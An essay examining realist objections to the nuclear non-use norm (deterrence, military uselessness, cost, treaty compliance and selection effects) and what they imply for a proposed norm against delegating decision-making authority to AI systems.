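# Realist objections to restraint norms, and what they imply for a norm against delegating authority to AI

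## Restraint norms and the realist objection

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Few people in the following decades expected this. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and in the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them. Political scientists still disagree about why no state has used one since 1945. Some credit a shared conviction that using such a weapon is wrong. Others belong to the realist school of international relations, which explains what states do by power, security and material interest. They argue that governments held back because using the weapons would have hurt them or gained them nothing. The dispute now also interests people who hope that a similar conviction could stop governments and companies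 from handing important decisions to AI systems.

Restraint between two nuclear-armed states is not very puzzling, since each could destroy the other. Restraint against opponents without nuclear weapons is harder to explain. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, a book about American decisions since 1945, lists several cases. The United States dropped conventional explosives on Vietnam equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs but never used a nuclear weapon there. In 1991 it could have used a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert, where the strike would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead and did not exploit it. The war that the United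 States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is another case.

Some of this record may be luck, as Tannenwald concedes. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in every year since 1945, 81 years without it would still occur about 44% of the time. In some years the chance was probably much higher. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. So the length of the record does not by itself show that either morality or fear strongly restrained governments.

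### Norms, taboos and calculations

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors should not do something they are able to do, such as use a weapon or hand over a decision. For example, soldiers can easily shoot a pilot parachuting from a wrecked aircraft, but most armies expect them not to.

A taboo is a restraint norm so strong that it rules the act out before anyone weighs the consequences. If no one on a starving expedition ever raises the idea of eating the dead, the expedition is under a taboo. If its members discuss the idea and vote against it, they may have a norm, but it isn't a taboo, because they considered the act. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), a review of research on non-use, quotes a definition of the nuclear taboo that includes "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness". That standard is demanding, and Tannenwald, who defends the idea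 of a nuclear taboo, calls the taboo "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition". Other scholars instead describe a tradition of non-use, a weaker habit sustained by reputation and the fear of setting a precedent.

Deterrence, by contrast, prevents an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit it. An American president refrains from bombing Moscow, for example, because Russian missiles would then destroy American cities. Goddard and Larkin point out that a state without nuclear weapons may have a nuclear-armed patron who would retaliate for it. Even if there is no patron, an attacker has to worry that its example will make nuclear use more likely in later crises, perhaps against itself, which strategists call self-deterrence. An attacker may therefore have been deterred even if its enemy had no nuclear weapons.

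These terms rest on two ways of deciding, which political scientists call logics. Someone who follows the logic of consequences weighs the expected advantages and disadvantages, like a general who rejects a nuclear strike because the enemy's troops are too scattered for it to do much good. Someone who follows the logic of appropriateness asks what a person in their position ought to do. A general following this logic would reject the same strike because a decent army does not fight that way.

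Real decision-makers mix the two kinds of reason, sometimes in a single answer. On 7 April 2026 President Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal, then withdrew the threat the same day. *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the threat raised concern that he was considering nuclear strikes. On 23 April a reporter asked whether he would use a nuclear weapon. According to *Trump says he won't use nuclear weapons in Iran* (Landers and Finnegan, 2026), he replied, "We don't need it," because conventional bombing had already "decimated" the country, and then added, "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody." The first remark is about consequences and the second about appropriateness. When the subject came up again in October, he gave only the first kind of reason in the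 remarks quoted in *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Reuters, 2026): "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to."

### What realists deny

Even if Trump had never made or believed the remark about what nobody should be allowed to do, he presumably would not have used the weapon, because by his own account he had no use for it. Realists object that if interests alone would have produced the same conduct, the norm explains nothing. To credit the norm with anything, one has to find its independent force, meaning the restraint that would remain if deterrence, military uselessness and material cost were all absent.

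A case that isolates the norm's effect is hard to find because the other reasons for restraint are rarely all absent. Pickaxe Mountain, an Iranian facility under granite, at first looks like one. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, reports estimates that its core lies as deep as 100 metres, where even the largest American conventional bombs would struggle to destroy it. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Cook how those bombs might first dig into the mountainside so that a nuclear bomb dropped afterwards would do the most damage with, he hoped, little fallout. The claim that "we don't have to" use nuclear weapons may therefore be false for this target, and Iran cannot retaliate in kind.

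But there are also self-interested reasons not to launch a nuclear strike on Iran. A strike would probably not end Iran's whole nuclear programme or destroy its stockpile of enriched uranium. The analysts Cook interviewed also expect it to encourage other nuclear powers to use their weapons, and to push countries such as South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey towards building their own. Cook calls a nuclear strike very unlikely, and a realist can agree for these reasons without appealing to a taboo.

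Some of the consequences on that list are awkward for realists, though. A nuclear strike would do so much diplomatic damage partly because other governments regard it as a different kind of act from a conventional strike. An attacker who cares only about consequences may therefore hold back because of a norm that others hold. Whether to classify this restraint as a response to consequences or to a norm is partly a matter of choice, and some of the disagreement between the two sides comes from classifying it differently.

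A wider problem with the evidence is that non-use happened in only one stretch of history, alongside other things that could have caused it. Tannenwald names several: the major powers fought no conventional wars with each other, two superpowers dominated the world, and both accepted a division of Europe. Perhaps, as the political scientist John Mueller has argued, those powers stopped wanting large wars of any kind. But that does not explain non-use in Vietnam or the Falklands, where nuclear powers did go to war.

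Supporters of the realist objection can overlook the difference between showing that interests could have produced restraint and showing that they did. If a president had a prudential and a moral reason to hold back, and either would have been enough, then the fact that no bomb fell is equally poor evidence for either. Realists can reply that interests explain so much else about how states behave that they should be the starting assumption. That is reasonable, but it does not establish why a particular decision was made.

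People who press the objection also tend to run three different claims together:

1. There is no norm. Governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons, and commentators have mistaken the habit for a rule.
2. There is a norm, and people may sincerely believe in it, but it has no effect on what governments do.
3. The norm has some effect, but too little to outweigh a large gain.

According to Tannenwald, realists deny that a taboo exists, or deny that anyone can meaningfully distinguish it from material interests and the mere pattern of non-use. This position is close to the first two objections. The three objections are worth separating because evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

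The claim that there is no norm is the easiest to check. Non-use cannot prove that a norm exists, because non-use is what the norm is supposed to explain, but a shared expectation should produce other evidence. Tannenwald finds it in public opinion, in disarmament politics, and in Sweden and Switzerland, which once took for granted that they would acquire nuclear weapons but stopped thinking of them as ordinary arms. This is decent evidence for a restraint norm but weaker evidence for a taboo in the strict sense. Bunn notes that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Officials who make such estimates do not consider nuclear use unthinkable for everyone.

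Judging whether the norm has any effect means asking what would have happened without it, which requires records of how leaders reached their decisions. Tannenwald claims less than her critics sometimes suppose. She calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation, but does not say that it is the only cause or that it accounts for most of the restraint. She argues that norms make some actions more likely and others less likely, partly by limiting how states pursue their interests and partly by shaping those interests. If she is right, the claim that the norm has no effect is false.

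Even if she is right about all of that, the norm could still be too weak to outweigh a large gain. A norm that makes nuclear use less likely may fail when use would win a war. Goddard and Larkin describe a survey experiment by the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear attack on the terrorist group al-Qaeda and concluded that "norms create only weak constraints on behavior". Other researchers have since rerun the experiment with different wording and found stronger constraints. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, raises the more basic possibility that the taboo would break under enough pressure and that nobody has yet seen that pressure. The historical record can do little to rule this out, because if leaders would rarely have gained from breaking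 the norm, decades of keeping it are weak evidence of what a leader would do when the gain was large. Bunn lists situations in which leaders might think themselves better off after using a nuclear weapon, beginning with an attack on a non-nuclear state that has no nuclear ally.

### Delegating decisions to AI

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system the effective power to decide, so that no human makes the decision or can readily reverse it. An official who signs whatever the system proposes, because they lack the time or information to do otherwise, has delegated the decision even if it is still legally their own. Asking a system for advice is not delegation if the person checks the advice and sometimes overrules it.

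The stakes of delegating authority to AI vary widely. At the low end, a company lets a system reject job applicants and nobody reads the rejected files. Some people lose a chance at a job, but the company could return the decisions to recruiters next month. Further up, a finance ministry lets a system divide its budget among hospitals, schools and roads, and the officials who could once have drawn up an alternative have moved on. A mistake there affects millions of people and may take years to correct. At the high end, a system can launch nuclear weapons without a human order, and the damage from a mistake might be impossible to repair. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for an explicit ban on letting AI systems make launch decisions. It also acknowledges that some people see an advantage in delegation even here,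 because they think AI in nuclear command could strengthen deterrence.

People who want a norm against delegation worry that humans could gradually lose influence over their own institutions through a series of convenient decisions, and they doubt that laws alone will prevent it. In *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider proposes, among other rules, that nobody should require workers or students to automate, and that companies that lay people off to pay for AI should count as failures. The nuclear case appeals to supporters of such norms because it seems to prove that powerful actors can leave a powerful technology unused for generations.

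Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history, but mostly for purposes other than studying the norm against using nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history and grouped them into four topics: the early governance of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The norm against use is not one of the four. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz answers that such differences can make the comparison useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

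A norm against delegating authority to AI may differ from the nuclear norm in a way that matters to the realist objection: its breach payoff, which is what an actor gains by breaking a norm while others keep it, could be large and routine. A company that automates its hiring while its rivals still pay recruiters saves money every month. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who give in. If the nuclear norm had no effect, its history offers no support for a norm against delegation. If it had some effect but would have given way to a large enough gain, its history supports such a norm only for decisions where delegating gains little, which may not include a company's decision about whether to keep its recruiters.

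## The realist theory that norms follow power and interest

Realists expect states to break any norm, whether it concerns nuclear weapons or fishing rights, when they have enough to gain. They base this on a general theory of where norms come from and why states keep them. The theory has several versions, which differ on how much norms can influence what states do.

### Rules as products of power

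The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr gave an early version of this theory in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). Carr was attacking writers he called utopians, who believed that all nations shared an interest in peace. He thought this idea concealed a conflict between countries that wanted to keep what they had without fighting and countries that wanted to take it from them without fighting. A country that already holds an empire benefits from a rule against conquest, for example, and its leaders may sincerely come to believe that the rule is a moral truth. Domsalla's reading notes on the book include the line "Morality is the product of power." In a 2025 article, Rood traces Carr's contrast between utopians and realists to Karl Mannheim, a sociologist who studied how people's ideas depend on their place in society.

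Carr's argument is about who makes the rules, while the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained why states cannot rely on rules for protection. No government stands above states, so a country under attack can ask for help, but nobody has to send it. Waltz called this a "self-help" system.

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) builds on Waltz with five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain what the others intend, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions, none of which is about greed or malice, together give states reason to fear each other, look after themselves and seek more power than their rivals. A state has reason to fear even a peaceful neighbor, because the neighbor's next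 government may not be peaceful.

States in this world still cooperate, but each has to worry that the other side will cheat or gain more from the deal. An agreement that would make two rivals richer can fail because one would gain more and could use the extra wealth to buy weapons.

Mearsheimer defines institutions as sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete. He argues that the strongest states write these rules to keep or increase their power, and that the rules have "no independent effect on state behavior". NATO, for example, helped prevent a third world war, but he credits the peace to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. He calls NATO a tool the Americans used to manage that balance. He is writing about rules that states negotiate, and nobody negotiated the nuclear taboo, but his reasoning still applies to it if fear and self-interest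 dominate states' behavior.

He is less consistent about how little institutions matter. Elsewhere in the article he writes that they "matter only on the margins" and have "minimal influence", which allows them some effect. When the arguments for and against an act are nearly equal, a marginal influence can decide whether it happens.

Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), starts from rulers instead of states. Rulers want to stay in power, and they follow international principles when that helps them do so. Krasner calls the result organized hypocrisy, meaning that norms endure even though governments frequently violate them. A government can condemn foreign interference at the United Nations while arming rebels in a neighboring country. It can usually find a principle to justify this too, because the norm of protecting human rights conflicts with the norm of staying out of other countries' affairs.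 *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011) describes sovereignty as the dominant logic of appropriateness in political life, although logics of consequences often determine what states do.

Krasner's theory allows norms to be real, since leaders would not bother to profess a principle that nobody cared about. But the theory fits the norm against using nuclear weapons less well than it fits some others, because organized hypocrisy predicts frequent violations and no state has violated that norm since 1945. A realist therefore needs another explanation for how states could keep a rule perfectly for decades without the rule itself influencing them.

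### Four reasons to keep a rule

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, the American legal scholars Goldsmith and Posner (2021) restate the central claim of their 2005 book, that states make and keep international law because it serves their interests, given what other states want and how powerful they are. The book describes four situations in which a state may appear to be obeying a rule.

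In the simplest case, coincidence of interest, the state does what it would have done anyway. A navy at war may leave the enemy's small fishing boats alone because capturing them would waste its time. If a rule protects fishing boats, the navy complies with it, but the boats would have been just as safe without the rule.

In a coordination problem, states need to make the same choice, and no state gains by departing from it. International pilots, for example, need to share a language with air traffic controllers. Once most airports use English, an airport that abandons it endangers its own traffic. The rule is useful because it tells everyone what to expect, and nobody has to enforce it.

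Cooperation is harder, because each side would gain by cheating if the other did not respond. Two governments might each like to search the other's embassy for secrets. They refrain because each has an embassy that the other could search in return, and they will keep refraining only while both care about the future and can detect and respond to violations.

The last situation is coercion. A small country may stop seizing foreign merchant ships because a naval power has threatened to shell its main port. An observer who didn't know about the threat might conclude that the country had come to respect the freedom of the seas.

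The four situations can look the same for decades and then produce different behavior when circumstances change. If the fishing boats begin laying mines, the navy will capture them. If one government closes its embassy abroad, it has less reason to respect the other's. If the naval power declines, the small country can go back to seizing ships. A long record of compliance is therefore little help in predicting future compliance unless we know which situation produced it.

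Goldsmith and Posner think the terms of a treaty matter a good deal to whether states manage to cooperate, and they do not conclude that international law is useless. They also deny being realists in the political scientists' sense. They are more doubtful about agreements among many states, which they think mostly reduce to coordination and to deals between pairs of states. *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their book in the *Virginia Law Review*, replies that there is no theoretical reason to think international law ineffective, whether two states are involved or many. Even if states are self-interested, how much they can achieve with rules depends on what they stand to gain and whether they can punish cheating.

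### The selection argument

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics reported that states generally kept their treaties, even though other states rarely punished violations. They concluded that enforcement mattered little. They thought states usually broke treaties because the wording was ambiguous, the government lacked money or skill, or something changed that the government could not control. They proposed help and discussion as the remedy.

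Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

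States also choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. The treaties that exist are therefore likely to be easier to keep than those that states rejected or never considered. A high rate of compliance could mean that states keep their promises without enforcement, or that they make only promises that are easy enough to keep without it. The compliance rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Similarly, a company could promise never to let an AI system choose its chief executive, and keep the promise for decades because nobody there had wanted to do it.

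Downs and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by looking at a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how much it requires states to change what they would have done without it. If a country plans to build 100 missiles and signs a treaty that limits it to 100, the treaty has no depth. A limit of 60 would make it much deeper.

They then argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Suppose a country could gain $10 million by breaking a trade agreement for a year. The agreement is worth $3 million a year to it, and its partner can punish it only by suspending the agreement. If money loses 5% of its value for each year of delay, a three-year suspension would cost the country about $8.1 million and a four-year suspension about $10.6 million, so four years is enough to deter it. Suppose instead that a deeper agreement is worth $4 million a year, but breaking it would bring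 in $100 million. Even a permanent suspension would cost the country only $76 million, so it will cheat.

The same thing happens in Downs and colleagues' model, in which two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%. No threat, even of permanent suspension, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

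Several agreements fit the argument. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building no more of them, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. Trade agreements did become more demanding, but their enforcement also became stronger. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation against violators unless its members unanimously object, whereas the earlier trade regime had used sanctions only once.

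The best example is probably oil pollution at sea, because governments tried two rules for the same problem. From 1954 to 1978 they limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Then they required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The example does not isolate the effect of punishment, since the new rule also made violations easier to see, but it is unlikely that compliance improved because shipowners became more conscientious.

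Downs and colleagues also discuss cases that fit their argument less well. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. START, for example, cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues are unsure whether these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union that would have built the missing weapons no longer existed. This doubt is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to test, because one could explain almost any deep agreement that states kept without enforcement by saying that the states no longer wanted what they gave up.

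They make a larger concession near the end. In their view, changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They complain that policymakers know little about how to change ideas on purpose, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to create a norm, but they do not claim that norms are powerless.

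The selection argument needs adjustment before it applies to norms, because a norm can develop without anyone choosing it. Selection may still occur through which norms survive. If norms against very profitable acts tend to collapse early, the remaining norms will mostly forbid things that few people badly wanted to do.

### What realists concede

Realists do not claim that everyone is selfish, so a general who loathes killing civilians is consistent with realism. Goldsmith and Posner left a preference for obeying international law out of their theory, but they did not deny that leaders and citizens might have one. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* points out that Carr was no "pure realist". He demolished one utopia but thought people needed to build another, and in 1942 he published a plan for postwar Europe. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make useful agreements, such as Cold War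 arms control treaties, if the terms roughly match the distribution of power and address worries about cheating.

Mearsheimer's theory holds that states will not regularly keep a rule at the expense of their survival. A state that loses a war because it followed the rules may not exist to follow them next time. This claim is about vital interests, so a government that gives up a modest export market to keep a promise does not refute it.

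### What would count against the theory

If "interest" means whatever a leader wants, no observation could count against the realist theory. Suppose a president refuses to burn down a village because the idea disgusts him. One could say he had an interest in avoiding disgust, but then the theory would be true by definition and predict nothing.

Goldsmith and Posner partly guard against this by excluding a preference for complying with law from a state's interests. They argue that such a preference is an unenlightening explanation of compliance because it cannot show why states comply in some cases and not in others. But they otherwise leave a state's interests open and identify them with its leaders' preferences. The president's disgust would still count, since it is not a preference for obeying the law. Mearsheimer's version is easier to test because he specifies the interests in advance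 as survival and power relative to rivals.

Even then, realists can change their minds about what serves power. Ruggie (1995) recalls that American policymakers after the Second World War pursued institutional aims in their policy towards the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed them. Mearsheimer later explained NATO as an instrument of American power. Both judgements may be defensible, but a theory consistent with both does little to predict which institutions a powerful state will build.

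Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, raise a related difficulty by asking why powerful states put so much effort into institutions if institutions hardly matter. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and find the alternative more appealing. He allows that states occasionally miscalculate, but a lasting ideological attachment is more than that, and it makes ideas a cause of what the most powerful state does.

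He reported that realists expected NATO either to disappear after the Soviet collapse or to reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power. This forecast was also hard to refute, because only an unchanged NATO would clearly have contradicted it. The alliance survived and admitted several of its former enemies, which one could call reconstituting itself.

A norm that spread against the wishes of the strongest states would be better evidence against the theory. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the nuclear taboo spread this way. The United States resisted efforts to ban the use of nuclear weapons, while protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for a ban. A realist might answer that the great powers came to want the norm once each superpower could destroy the other. Tannenwald replies that this stalemate became a factor only in the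 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. If she is right, power does not explain where the norm came from. It could still explain why states obeyed the norm, because a government can oppose a ban on a weapon that it has no good use for.

A researcher could test whether states obey norms by looking for a government that kept a restraint although its leaders believed that breaking it would bring a large gain in security with few drawbacks. The researcher would have to list the gains and drawbacks before looking at the decision, and could not count a leader's moral discomfort as a drawback. Constructivists would object that norms may already have shaped the interests on the list. One such case would not refute Mearsheimer, since he allows for mistakes, but a series of such cases under different leaders would be hard for him to explain.

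## Deterrence, military uselessness and cost as explanations of non-use

An analyst weighing the gains and drawbacks of a nuclear strike before looking at what the government decided would ask whether anyone would retaliate, whether the strike would achieve anything militarily, and what other drawbacks it would have. Realists base an explanation of non-use on each question. Together, the three explanations account for much of the record since 1945, but they fail under different conditions.

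### Deterrence

How well a threat deters depends on how much damage it would do and how likely the other side thinks it is to be carried out. Goddard and Larkin complain that recent research lumps these together as "fear of retaliation", although strategists have argued for decades about which matters more. Kenneth Waltz thought the damage was enough, because a government doesn't need complicated calculations to see that attacking a nuclear power is folly, even if retaliation is only possible. Thomas Schelling worried more about whether opponents would believe the threat, and wrote at length about how leaders could show they meant it.

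The disagreement affected policy. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration threatened to answer aggression with a massive nuclear attack. Critics objected that in a crisis the United States would have to choose between surrender and suicide, and an opponent might reasonably expect it to surrender. Later strategists planned smaller responses that would do less damage but that a president might actually order. In principle a government can trade the severity of a threat against its credibility. A 1% chance of losing a hundred cities and a 50% chance of losing two both carry an expected loss of one city, though few leaders would see them as equivalent.

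States without nuclear weapons have attacked states that had them, as Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence*, so the scale of the damage these weapons can do is not enough on its own to deter attack. The attackers presumably did not expect a nuclear reply, and deterrence theory alone does not explain their confidence.

When the opponent has no nuclear weapons, deterrence has to come from a nuclear-armed patron or from fear of setting a precedent. Ukraine has no formal nuclear ally, but the Biden administration signalled to Russia that using nuclear weapons there would be unacceptable. Costlow (2023), in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, suggests that nuclear use can raise the stakes for states that had been content to watch a war and draw them into it.

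A patron's threat to retaliate on an ally's behalf has a credibility problem, because carrying it out would put the patron's own cities at risk. In *Deterrence, Norms, and the Uncomfortable Realities of a New Nuclear Age*, Brown (2020) imagines China using low-yield nuclear weapons on Taiwanese bases and coastal defences without harming any Americans, and doubts that the United States would then think it worth the risk to intervene. Brown is a realist about these matters, but his argument makes non-use harder for realists to explain, because fear of patrons can't account for much restraint if patrons are unreliable.

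Fear of setting a precedent is also central to the political scientist T. V. Paul's account of non-use as a tradition. This fear should matter most to a country with strong conventional forces, which has more to lose if using nuclear weapons becomes ordinary. But the harm is distant and uncertain, and a government that is losing a war may not care much about crises decades away.

### Military uselessness

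Nuclear weapons are good at destroying large, concentrated targets such as ports and massed armies. Guerrillas scattered through a forest offer few such targets. Brown reports an estimate that the United States would have needed around 3,000 nuclear weapons a year to achieve the aims of its bombing campaign against North Vietnam.

Fallout makes nuclear weapons even less useful. A bomb that explodes near the ground throws up radioactive soil, which the wind can carry over the attacker's own troops or the land it hoped to occupy. A country that can afford nuclear weapons also usually has conventional weapons that can destroy most of the remaining targets. Jeffrey Lewis and Scott Sagan, whose work Goddard and Larkin discuss, would reserve nuclear weapons for targets that nothing else can reliably destroy. There are few such targets, and the number falls as conventional weapons improve.

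A weapon can work and still offer little gain over the next best option. A small nuclear weapon might have worked against Iraqi troops in 1991, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in about a hundred hours without one. A realist can therefore explain the restraint by how little a nuclear weapon would have added.

Military uselessness is a weaker explanation of non-use in general. Whether a weapon is useful depends on the war, and armies can adapt a weapon to new targets if they expect to use it. Over eighty years, somebody would probably have found a good military use for a nuclear weapon, and in that case something other than uselessness must explain the restraint.

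### Other costs

A government that uses nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation can still lose the support of friendly governments. American officials reviewing nuclear policy in the 1970s warned that Asian allies might object strongly to non-Asians using nuclear weapons against Asians. Chinese and Indian officials have reportedly warned Russia against using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and Russia has a practical reason to heed them because it has been seeking military equipment abroad.

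Proliferation is another reason not to use nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan might build their own if China used one against Taiwan, and the United States might enlarge its arsenal. China could then be less secure even if it won the island.

Costlow, who collects these reasons, adds that a leader who cares about honour might not want to look desperate. Albania's prime minister, for example, called Russia's nuclear threats against Ukraine "cowardly". Costlow also says that leaders or their publics might think nuclear use immoral, though he doubts that this matters much in Russia or China.

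He says he is listing reasons that might restrain a government, not predicting what any government will do. Realists who use such a list to explain past restraint need to estimate how large each disadvantage was and compare it with the gain.

### A rule for interpreting restraint

A simple rule shows what that comparison involves. Suppose a government breaks the norm if

G > pD + C + N

G is what the government gains over its best alternative, p is the chance of retaliation, D is the damage retaliation would do, and C is the other material costs. N is the norm's weight, or how much the government would give up to avoid doing something it thinks wrong. Realists who think the norm has no effect hold that N is zero.

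Suppose a strike is worth 10 units to a government but carries a 20% chance of retaliation that would do 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 20, so the government would hold back whether it had strong scruples or none. Its restraint is therefore no evidence about N. The same is true if nobody can retaliate but the strike is worth only 3 and the other costs come to 4.

Now suppose that the strike is worth 10, nobody can retaliate, and the other costs are 4. Without a norm, the government would gain a net 6 by striking. If it refrains anyway, N must be at least 6.

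That conclusion is very sensitive to small risks of large damage. If a patron has a 5% chance of retaliating and would inflict damage of 100, the minimum value of N falls from 6 to 1. At 6% it falls to zero. No historian can distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk from outside a war, so a realist can nearly always find enough danger to explain the restraint. The relevant risk is the one leaders themselves perceived, and establishing it requires records of their deliberations.

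A breach would set a maximum for N. If the government in the last example had struck, N would have to be below 6. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the nuclear record gives only minimums.

The rule also simplifies in two ways that favour realists. It counts other governments' disapproval in C, as a material cost, even though a norm produces that disapproval. It also leaves out taboos in the strict sense, because a government under such a taboo would never estimate G.

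### Accurate low-yield weapons

Newer nuclear weapons change several of these quantities at once. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of about 300 kilotons, and half of its warheads would land within roughly 120 to 200 metres of the target. The B61-12, a newer guided bomb, has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's, and half of the bombs may land within five metres of the target.

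Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a US attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but might kill as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. The estimate assumes that the bombs explode in the air, which limits fallout, and it applies only to silos. Even a small nuclear weapon would kill many people in a crowded city.

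If mass death is part of the cost of nuclear use, a weapon that kills hundreds instead of millions should lower that cost. An attacker might lose fewer allies, and it could hit military targets that were previously too close to a town. Suppose the old weapon offers a gain of 6 at a cost of 10 against an opponent who can't retaliate. A government without scruples doesn't use it. If the new weapon raises the gain to 8 and lowers the cost to 3, the same government strikes unless N is at least 5.

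The same weapons should make that government's opponents more cautious. A threat to answer a small nuclear attack with another small one is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country, so an opponent considering a first strike faces a higher p. Strategists who stress the size of the punishment therefore tend to expect more nuclear use, while those who stress credibility tend to expect less. Both could be right about different governments. It is unclear which effect will be larger, and Larkin and Goddard (2025) admit in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* that nobody knows how precision weapons will affect non-use.

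Under a strict taboo, a nuclear weapon's yield and accuracy would not affect whether governments used it. If governments with accurate weapons and good targets still refused to use them, that would be decent evidence of a taboo on nuclear weapons as such. If they did use them, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because people who objected to older weapons for killing civilians might sincerely object less to a weapon that killed few. N could therefore fall along with C.

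In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, previewed a review of nuclear strategy that officials say will recommend more options for limited nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him asking for "rationally employable, limited options". He contrasted these with large strategic strikes, whose costs would be out of proportion to the stakes of the war and which political leaders would probably refuse to order. Earlier critics of massive retaliation doubted its credibility for the same reasons.

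He also wants options for regional crises in which American survival is not at stake, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who runs the review with him, says the purpose is to make adversaries less willing to consider using such weapons. Neither man made clear whether the United States would use the new weapons only in response to a nuclear attack or might also use them first.

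Critics expect the reduced drawbacks of using lower-yield weapons to matter more. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley warned in November that leaders may see these weapons as more "usable" (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The analyst Joe Cirincione argues that a limited nuclear war would probably not stay limited (Firstpost, *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’*, 2026). If he is right, using even a small bomb first against a nuclear-armed opponent still carries a high expected damage from retaliation. His objection is weaker when the opponent has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed patron.

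Colby's argument sounds realist because it is about interests and proportion. But his prediction that leaders would refuse to order a massive strike does not explain why. A president might fear the consequences or be unwilling to kill millions of people.

### Gas in the Second World War

Chemical weapons are another test of the material explanations. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but the countries fighting in Europe in the Second World War mostly did not use it on the battlefield.

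Realists have a fairly strong explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not fight each other with gas in the Second World War. Each side warned that it would retaliate in kind. Hitler murdered people with gas in concentration camps, so he had no moral objection to it, yet he did not use it against the D-Day landings, where it might have been decisive. According to Costlow, some Soviet strategists in the 1980s cited Hitler's fear of chemical retaliation as evidence that even a massive war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Gas was also awkward to use, because it depended on the wind and burdened supply lines, and the armies were poorly prepared for it. Japan did use gas in China, where it had little reason to fear retaliation in kind.

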